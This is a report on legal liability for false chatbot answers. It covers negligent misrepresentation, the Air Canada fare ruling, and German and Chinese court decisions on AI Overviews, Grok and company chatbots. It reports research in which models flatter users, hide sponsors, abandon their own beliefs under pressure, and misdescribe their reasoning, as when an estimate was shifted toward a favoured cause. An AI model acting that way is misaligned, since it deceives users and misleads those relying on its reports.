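# Legal liability for chatbot falsehoods and its effect on AI truthfulness

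## Kinds of untruthfulness and what a legal claim requires

Legal liability for chatbot falsehoods means that a person or company may have to pay, or face another penalty, because an AI system gave false information. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text which words are likely to follow which, and can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. Judges have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and people have sued OpenAI and Google for defamation, which involves false statements of fact that injure a person's reputation.

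Liability may also change the technology, because companies that lose money over false answers have a reason to build systems that give fewer of them. Whether they do depends on which falsehoods cost money and who pays. AI researchers have names for the ways an answer can mislead, and lawyers for what a claimant must prove.

In this report, the developer builds the model, the deployer offers it to the public, and the user asks it questions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should behave, gives the example of "Aria from TechCorp", an assistant that runs on Claude but has a name and personality chosen by TechCorp. Here Anthropic is the developer, TechCorp is the deployer (Anthropic's term is "operator"), and the customer typing to Aria is the user, who may not know that Anthropic is involved. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI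 is with ChatGPT.

### How an answer can mislead

A plain error is simply a wrong answer. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public radio, reported that three of them, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, still named Francis as Pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Other errors concern decisions that people are about to make. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the American midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.

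A hallucination is a fluent, specific output that the model has made up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles from three different universities, and none had the right title or year. The chatbots had no web search, which would probably have helped. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model that has had only that training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to abstain, meaning to decline or answer "I don't know". Most tests of models discourage this, because they award one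 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

Overconfidence concerns the tone of an answer. Researchers call a system calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once without the crucial detail, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". This figure somewhat overstates the models' overconfidence, since the raters did not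 count "likely" as a hedge and the models were told to be concise. But hedges were also a poor guide to error, appearing in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

An answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini described an investment fund with the words "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns" and left out the high risks. Philosophers use the term "paltering" for true statements that leave a false impression.

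A pure omission contains no statement to point to, not even a slanted one. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) set up a travel assistant whose instructions mentioned that certain airlines were sponsors. The simulated user asked to book a cheaper flight with a different airline. Ten openly available models brought up the sponsored flight anyway in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they failed to disclose clearly that the airline was a sponsor. Persuasion of this sort seldom requires fabrication. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for others, while the gap for outright fabrication was 3 points.

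Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot might be doing this when it assures a hopeful user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that one falsehood can have several causes. The model may lack good information. It may have learned that the evidence is mixed but still agree with the user because human raters rewarded agreement during training, which would be sycophancy. Or it may be producing the false belief to serve a goal, such as keeping the user engaged. Only this last case is deception in the strict sense of producing a false belief as a means to an end, though the paper uses the word for any output that systematically misleads. A reader cannot tell from the claim about the supplement which of these causes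 produced it.

Finally, a system can give a false account of its own nature or reasoning. A chatbot may claim to be human, for example, and Anthropic forbids deployers to make Claude do so when a user sincerely asks. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false account of reasoning. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that a bet on the answer would send money to a good or a bad cause. In one run, the good cause won if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, moved to 48 million, which it said was its honest answer however the question was framed, and ended at 36 million. Some models from other developers wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. The bet is artificial, and because most of the tests were developed on Claude models, the results do not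 rank one company's models against another's. They show that a system's description of its own reasoning can be untrue even when nobody has asked it to lie.

Researchers measure these failings unevenly. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that all 50 tested for fabricated content, nine tested for omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

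### Truthfulness and honesty

A system is truthful when what it says matches the facts. It is honest when what it says matches what it internally represents as true, and is not meant to mislead. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the core of the difference in logical form:

- Truthful: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*.

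Neither property guarantees the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has a neat case for each direction. A man who declares that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is honest even if there are none. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere. The comrade happens to have gone to the cemetery, so the prisoner has told the truth while trying to lie. (The words themselves are slippery. The encyclopedia calls a statement "truthful" when the speaker believes it, and so does Anthropic, which is honesty in the sense used here.)

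*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It then tests whether the answer changes under pressure, for instance when the model is asked to write a press statement that would go better with a falsehood. GPT-4o contradicted its own belief in 44.5% of cases. The cases were designed to tempt the model, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday behaviour, and the models tested date from early 2025. More importantly, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had correct beliefs more often (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

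Training can also make a single model's statements diverge from its beliefs. Liang and colleagues compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, with a version trained further to satisfy users in a simulated shop. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the original model claimed that the feature was there 11.8% of the time, and the retrained version did so 67.9% of the time. Liang and colleagues estimated the retrained model's beliefs separately and found that, for the most part, it still tracked the facts but had stopped reporting them.

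Evans and colleagues would nonetheless set public standards for truthfulness first. An outsider can check whether a statement is true without finding out what the system believes, and a rule that required only honesty could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a civil claim, one private party, the claimant, asks a court to hold another, the defendant, responsible for a loss. The claim consists of elements, and the claimant must normally prove all of them to win. Negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on to their detriment, contains all the usual elements. The Tennessee courts take their version from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a chapter for legal practitioners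 in North Carolina, divides the same wrong into six points for a jury, from the supply of the information to the resulting financial damage.

Suppose a building merchant's chatbot tells a customer that a certain tile withstands frost, and the tiles crack on the customer's terrace in the first winter. The customer must show that the merchant had a duty to take care over what it told buyers, which is plausible between a business and someone it expects to act on its advice. The statement must have been false. The merchant must have been at fault, perhaps because nobody tested the chatbot against the product catalogue. The customer must have relied on the answer, and a buyer who had already chosen the tile for its colour would struggle to show this. The claim fails on causation if the tiles cracked because a builder laid them badly. The customer must also have suffered damage, here the price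 of a new terrace.

Other claims have different requirements. A defamation claimant must prove publication rather than reliance, because the person who sues is usually not the one the statement deceived. Publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than the claimant. The required degree of fault also varies. A public figure suing for defamation in the United States must prove actual malice, which is knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard of whether it was. A claim over a defective product, by contrast, may require no proof of carelessness, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

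The elements of negligent misrepresentation track truthfulness more closely than honesty. An honest mistake can support a claim, because the claimant has to prove falsity and carelessness but not intent to deceive. Sartre's prisoner meant to deceive, but his statement was true, so it could not support a claim.

The law can respond to a falsehood through private suits, court sanctions and regulatory action. A private suit requires someone who knows of the harm and can afford to sue, and if it succeeds, it normally ends in compensation. A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes on a lawyer or party for misconduct in a case before it. The judge can penalize the person who used a chatbot even if nobody believed an invented citation or lost anything by it. A regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission in the United States, acts for the public under a statute. It can often proceed without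 proof that any particular consumer lost money, if the statement was likely to mislead and was material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions. It may seek a payment and an order that the company change its conduct.

### The argument from liability to truthfulness

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises work by legal scholars who suggest that liability for harm done by AI applications will realign companies' financial incentives and encourage them to design safer products. The argument needs four premises to apply to falsehoods.

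1. *The law can make someone pay for a harmful falsehood.* There must be a claim that fits the case, a claimant who finds it worth bringing and a defendant with money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which deals with AI systems that give legal help, lists the obvious obstacles: contract terms that limit liability, the expense of proving a case, and young companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do.

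2. *The cost reaches whoever can change the model.* *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law the principle that liability should sit with the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. For a fault in the model itself, that party will often be the developer. The person who pays in the first instance may be a deployer or a user, and the cost then has to travel back to the developer through contracts, lost customers or further lawsuits. It can travel the other way as well. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a developer that is itself liable and recovers the money from deployers by charging higher fees for access.

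3. *That party's cheapest way to cut the cost is to make the model more truthful.* The exam arithmetic of Kalai and colleagues suggests how this might work. Let a wrong answer cost *c* points instead of nothing. A guess is now worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is one half when *c* is 1 and three quarters when *c* is 3. As the penalty rises, a model trained on such scores should abstain more and assert fewer falsehoods. The premise also requires that this be cheaper than the alternatives, among them a disclaimer (a notice that answers may be wrong and that users should check them), a filter that blocks certain names or topics, and an insurance policy.

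4. *The untruths that the law penalises are typical enough of dishonesty at large for the improvement to carry over.* A developer who trains a model to stop inventing court cases, for example, would have to end up with a model that is also less inclined to flatter its users, hide a sponsor or misdescribe its own reasoning.

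## The Air Canada ruling and negligent misrepresentation

Lawyers who ask whether a company must pay for its chatbot's falsehoods usually start with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over an air fare. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, C$812.02. The nine-page decision, dated 14 February 2024, goes through a claim of negligent misrepresentation step by step.

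### What the chatbot told Moffatt

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers when a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. Moffatt kept a screenshot. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

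Moffatt booked a one-way ticket for the next day for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a ticket home for the 18th for $845.38. They had also phoned the airline on the day of the death, and by their account an employee told them the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying for it afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and spent much of the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 they sent the screenshot. An employee replied that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. It still did not pay the refund. (By the tribunal's own dates, Moffatt first applied a day before flying home. The request for that ticket may therefore have been in time even under the airline's policy, but the tribunal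 did not discuss this.)

### The five elements

The tribunal took its test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen (D.J.) v. Cognos Inc* (1993), which lists five requirements.

The first requirement is a duty of care. The full wording, which Alexi's *What is the test for a finding of negligent misrepresentation?* quotes from a later British Columbia case, calls for a "special relationship" between the parties. The tribunal found a duty in one sentence, because Air Canada was selling a service and Moffatt was a consumer. The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate entity" theory is thus the tribunal's interpretation of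 an unexplained claim, though commentators often attribute it to Air Canada. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Second, the statement must be "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading". The airline could hardly contest this, since its reason for refusing the refund was that the chatbot had been wrong.

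The third requirement is negligence, and the tribunal's reasoning on it is thin. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. This supports a customer's decision to believe the chatbot, but it does little to show how carefully the airline had built or tested it. The tribunal had no evidence on that question, and in effect it inferred carelessness from the error and the airline's silence. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets the lack of evidence and suggests that Air Canada might have described the chatbot's training and testing to show that the answer was wrong but not negligent. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) identifies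 this ruling and a later German one as a possible trend towards strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for what chatbots say on companies' own websites.

Fourth, the customer must have reasonably relied on the statement. The tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Fifth, the reliance must have caused a loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay the full fare. The tribunal believed them, partly because they had looked into the discount beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards.

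Air Canada also argued that its tariff, the standing terms on which it carries passengers, excluded liability. This might have been its strongest defence, but the airline never produced the relevant part of the tariff, and the tribunal refused to rely on its account of the contract. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among legal scholars, points out that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers, and an employee had argued the airline's case. The decision leaves open two questions raised by Kelvin Low, another scholar in the exchange: whether the missing term was an "entire agreement" clause, which confines a deal to its written terms, and whether such a clause would hold against a consumer.

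### The damages

The tribunal set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false answer. It accepted $380 as the reduced fare because Air Canada, which knew the real figure, offered no other. It then added the fixed charges and taxes that Moffatt would have had to pay in any case. The decision's own line items give these results:

| Canadian dollars | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
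|---|---|---|---|
| Price Moffatt paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 |
| Price with a $380 fare | 464.23 | 505.25 | 969.48 |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 |

The tribunal awarded $650.88, which is $20 too little because of two $10 errors. It put the reduced price of the first flight at $474.23, although the components it lists ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23. It also gave the total paid as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36. Moffatt had the total right. Their calculated loss of $880.36 is exactly $1,640.36 less two fares of $380, but the tribunal mistakenly changed it to $870.36.

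With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the order came to $812.02. Air Canada also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the airline could not show that they had.

### Changing the facts

Since Moffatt needed all five elements, small changes to the story show which errors would have cost Air Canada nothing.

If Moffatt would have flown at any price, the false answer did not cause the purchase, and the claim would probably fail on the fifth element. It might still succeed as a claim for the missed discount, which is roughly what the tribunal awarded. The airline's policy excluded requests made after travel, so a correct answer could have prompted Moffatt to ask for the discount before leaving.

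If Moffatt had read the answer and then taken the train, there would have been no reliance. A customer who opens the link, notices the contradiction and books anyway would struggle to call the reliance reasonable.

A disclaimer under the chat window would make the result harder to predict. It would weaken the fourth element, and perhaps the third, because warning people is one way of taking care. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, Sookman asks whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that one knows to be unreliable, but does not answer. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the Canadian law firm McMillan, recommends disclaimers but adds that they may not fully protect a company. Air Canada did not rely on a disclaimer, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether one would have worked. Its view that customers need not check one part of a website against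 another suggests that it would have given a general notice little weight.

A vague answer is much safer for the company. "Discounts may be available to bereaved travellers, and conditions apply" is true, so the second element fails, and nobody could sensibly plan a journey around it. General information also seldom supports a claim. The Federal Court of Appeal (2006) applied the same five requirements to a suit by people who said Canada's immigration material for skilled workers had deceived them, and it found nothing that needed a trial. A company that fears this kind of claim therefore has a reason to make its chatbot less specific, which leads to fewer false statements but also fewer useful ones.

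The second element covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so an answer can meet it by leaving something out. If the chatbot had described the discount and the refund form accurately but omitted the rule that customers must apply before they travel, every sentence would have been true. Moffatt would then have had to persuade the tribunal that the answer implied a right to apply later. The law covers more in this respect than most of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, few of which test for omissions. But it still requires a statement that the omission makes misleading. It would have been much harder to sue over a chatbot that never mentioned bereavement fares at all.

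Finally, the chatbot might have said something false but harmless, such as giving the wrong year for the introduction of Air Canada's bereavement fares. Even if the error was careless and the customer believed it, the customer would have no claim because they lost nothing.

### The limits of the ruling

The decision does not bind other courts. McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out that the ruling is "not a court decision". Moffatt argued the case without a lawyer against an airline that barely defended itself. A company with counsel, a copy of its own contract and records of its testing would be harder to beat.

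There is also a problem with treating it as a case about AI. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McMillan suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prepared replies, in which case the error could have been an outdated script. A spokesperson told National Magazine that Air Canada had developed it before generative AI was available. If so, nothing hallucinated. Somebody had probably written the wrong sentence, or failed to update it, and the airline could put it right by editing the text. Sookman added a note to his commentary after this came out: on that account, the case confirms old law about programmed computers and gives no insight into how courts will treat AI. I would not go quite so far as to call it irrelevant, since the tribunal

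 never asked what kind of program it was dealing with, and its reasoning would apply equally to a language model on the same website.

The case also leaves open whether the company that built a chatbot would have to pay. Air Canada could have tried to bring a supplier into the case, but it did not. Meghan Bridges, a litigator interviewed by National Magazine, says "the big unanswered question" is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. If it does not, the developer can be made to pay only through its contract with the deployer, and it could argue that the deployer had trained or configured the chatbot badly.

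### Later rulings on company chatbots

The ruling seems so far to have influenced legal advice more than judgments. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still used it as the starting point for South Africa. In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar case that an American court had decided.

The closest parallel is a German case in which the chatbot did make something up. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the beauty clinic Aesthetify and has published the judgment. Aesthetify's two directors are doctors known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the clinic's chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications by calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training,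 and the last two titles do not exist. According to Aesthetify, a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's website texts and frequently asked questions, which never described the directors as specialists.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that users know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' correct profiles. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool over which the clinic had enough control. It noted that after the complaint, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". Since these changes were easy to make afterwards, the court reasoned, the clinic could have made them before launch, because prospective patients were bound to ask about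 specialists. The court also rejected the idea that consumers distrust chatbots, saying that many trust a computer's answer more than a person's and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to disbelieve. It left open what would happen if a user had provoked the error with a leading question.

The German claim rested on unfair competition law, under which a misleading statement is enough if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision, so no customer had to have relied on the answer and lost money. The remedy differed accordingly. The association recovered €260 in costs for its warning letter, and the clinic must not repeat the claims or it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment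 as not final in June 2026.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a decision that Song and Wang date to December 2025. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, gives the reasoning in detail. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

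The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration, the company had not used the chatbot to make one on its behalf, and ordinary people would not reasonably rely on such an offer. On the false information, the court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault. It said a provider must keep out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use industry-standard accuracy measures. The court found no fault because the company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The user also had not proved any loss, or that the false information about the campus had influenced the decision about where to apply. Neither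 side appealed.

The courts disagree about warnings. The Hangzhou court counted them in the company's favour, and one of its judges commented that the public should verify what AI tells them. The Hamm court refused to assume that consumers do. The courts may differ partly because the chatbots were discussing different subjects. Air Canada can check a statement about its own fares, and a clinic knows which of its doctors are specialists, but no company can check in advance everything a general-purpose chatbot might say. The Hangzhou court stressed how little a provider can foresee or control individual answers.

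The legal test also affects how much a company gains by making its chatbot more accurate. Under the Hangzhou approach, a provider that has posted warnings and adopted the usual techniques pays nothing for the errors that remain, so it has little legal reason to do better than its competitors. If courts follow the Air Canada tribunal and infer carelessness from the error, each further mistake can cost the company money, but only if a customer has lost enough to make a claim worthwhile.

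A Chinese incident from May 2026 falls between these cases. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (张, 2026) reports that an AI app told a customer in Zhenjiang that it had reserved a restaurant table, and gave the arrival time and number of guests. The app had no booking function, and the restaurant did not accept bookings through it. The app was general-purpose, like the one in Hangzhou, but the false statement concerned its own service, which its provider could easily have checked. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar quoted in the article, argues that a provider cannot use hallucination as a defense if it has led users into unreasonable reliance. The article mentions no lawsuit. When its reporter later tried to book a table, the app replied that it could not make reservations but could explain how to make them.

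## Whether a chatbot's words count as its operator's own

Before a court can ask whether a company was careless about a chatbot's false answer, it has to decide whose answer it was, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution is easy for the fixed text of a website, because someone at the company wrote or approved it. But nobody at the company writes a language model's reply, and usually nobody there reads it before the user does. The tribunal in the Air Canada case dealt with this briefly by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Attribution is harder to settle for a system that answers questions about any person or subject.

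Suppose a user asks whether Miller Roofing is a scam, and the chatbot says yes because it has confused the firm with another Miller. Arguably, the chatbot's operator has made a false statement, just as if it had printed one in a brochure. The operator will prefer to say that it only passed on what other people had written on the web. It might also say that the chatbot is merely a tool, like a word processor, and blame the user for prompting the answer with a loaded question.

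Whether a chatbot's words count as its operator's own affects how much the operator gains from accuracy. A company that is liable for everything its chatbot says from the moment a user sees it has a reason to prevent errors, while one that is liable only for errors someone has reported needs a good way to handle complaints.

### The Munich judgment

In a decision of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26), the Munich Regional Court I considered these questions for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One claimant was a publishing house with twelve imprints, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other was a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines, mainly on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

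On 20 January 2026, that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Six days later, it produced a similar one. Together, the two overviews claimed that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, billed them based on phone calls that never took place, failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, and changed names to avoid being traced. They also advised readers on how to respond.

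Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies, and Google offered no substantive rebuttal.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the search still returned much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

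German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to harm someone else causes. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google argued that AI Overviews were also indirect interferers because they automatically display other people's information. It said the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the publishers had dealings with the other firms. It also submitted bad reviews from the publishers' customers.

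The court held that Google was a direct interferer. The system had summarised and assessed the search results in its own words and under its own headings, beginning with a "Yes", which is more than a list of links provides. Above all, its output included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges also considered why courts treat search engines leniently. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search company can't investigate the claims on the pages it finds because it has no contact with the people who wrote them. The Munich court thought neither reason applied to the summaries, because people can manage without them and Google can compare a summary with its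 source pages without contacting anyone.

Google's position would also have left a gap in the law. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written about someone else. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for an invented claim that was not obviously false. This is probably the court's best argument, because it does not depend on whether a machine can be an author.

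At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it with further research. German press law already applies this rule to front-page headlines, which many people read without turning to the article inside. An overview is likewise complete in itself, and these gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

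The court left open the possibility that Google has to check an overview only after a complaint. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by two routes and Google had still not checked. It rejected only the further condition that the violation must be obvious. The judgment therefore leaves some doubt about whether a company would be liable if it corrected an error promptly after the first report.

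Google could have been liable even if its system had stuck to its sources. Some of the accusations, such as the one about ignoring customers' letters, may have come from online reviews. The court held that Google had made these accusations its own by rewriting them, and that it had to show they were true because they were so damaging. Reviews by unknown customers did not show this. Under this approach, a summary has to be true as well as faithful to its sources.

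The court treated the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But the opinion rested on the false link to the other firms. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction.

The court refused two of the publishers' requests. It would not forbid the claim that they worked with a certain debt-collection company, because it thought the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also would not forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, because neither overview said so, though readers might draw that conclusion for themselves. A German court can prohibit an implied claim only if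 it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. This makes paltering (misleading people with true statements) considerably harder to stop than an outright falsehood.

### What the order requires

Google must stop making the listed claims about the publishers in overviews like these. For each future breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or order its managers detained for up to six months. The court awarded the publishers no damages, so the judgment itself requires Google to pay only 80% of the court costs and of both sides' lawyers' fees.

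This is an interim order, which a court can make quickly on credible evidence from the claimant, without the full proof a final judgment needs. The publishers had to show an unlawful statement and a risk that it would recur. They did not have to show that they had lost a customer or that Google was at fault, so it made no difference how carefully Google had built its system. Google said there was no risk of recurrence because the text had already changed. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

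An order like this is easier to win than compensation, but it requires less of the company. Google could comply by suppressing overviews about two publishers while its system continued to confuse other businesses with one another.

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information supplied by its users is not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. The Munich court held that Google could not rely on this protection, often called hosting immunity, because it had done more than host when it produced the overviews. Even when the immunity applies, the same article allows national courts to order the host to end an infringement.

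*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that Google was set to appeal, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) repeated in July that Google intended to. The regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* page lists the injunction as in force and records no ruling on an appeal. Under German procedure, interim cases cannot go to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could consider AI Overviews only if the parties fought a full action. It may reach the general question sooner through the clinic chatbot case, in which the Hamm court allowed an appeal.

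### Other German rulings

Before the Munich decision, another German court had held an AI company responsible for its system's words. In LG Hamburg (2025), an order of 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court considered a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users publicly from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 Grok had listed German organisations that it said depended on state funding, and claimed that the campaigning association Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money.

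The court ordered xAI to stop, holding that xAI operated the account and had adopted the statement by presenting it there. It also rejected the idea that users would not take an AI's posts as factual claims, because Grok described its answers as based on facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that xAI had the burden of proving the statement true and made no submission on the point. The order is good evidence of how a German court approaches attribution, but it is very short, and the court heard only one side of the factual dispute. The facts also favoured Campact, because Grok had posted the claim publicly under its own name. A private chat would also have raised the question of who had received the claim.

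In the same month, the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a claim about an AI Overview. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court accepted that an incorrect overview could be unlawful under competition law, but found that this one was not false.

The Hamm court, which ruled against the beauty clinic, dealt most directly with the argument that a language model is too independent for its words to be attributed to anyone. In their decision, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the judges compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. The Federal Court of Justice had already treated that program's output as the conduct of the company offering it. The judges acknowledged that, unlike with the contract program, nobody writes a language model's sentences in advance, but in both cases a company had decided to let software answer customers without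 a person checking each reply. The judges also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party whose misconduct the clinic might have only a limited duty to monitor.

German courts have so far given little help to companies that blame the user's prompt. The Hamm court did not need to decide this, because the questions asked of the clinic's chatbot were neutral. The word "scam" in the Munich search was leading, but Google's own autocomplete had suggested it. The Munich court in any case held that the publishers were complaining about the answer, not the question. A user who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into an accusation would present a harder case.

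Vetrugno finds that the Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm courts applied different statutes but reached the same conclusion. LG Berlin II (2026), delivered four days after the Munich judgment, partly breaks this pattern. A perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks because AI Overviews and the chat-like AI Mode named cheap imitations of its perfumes and linked to the sellers. Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication.

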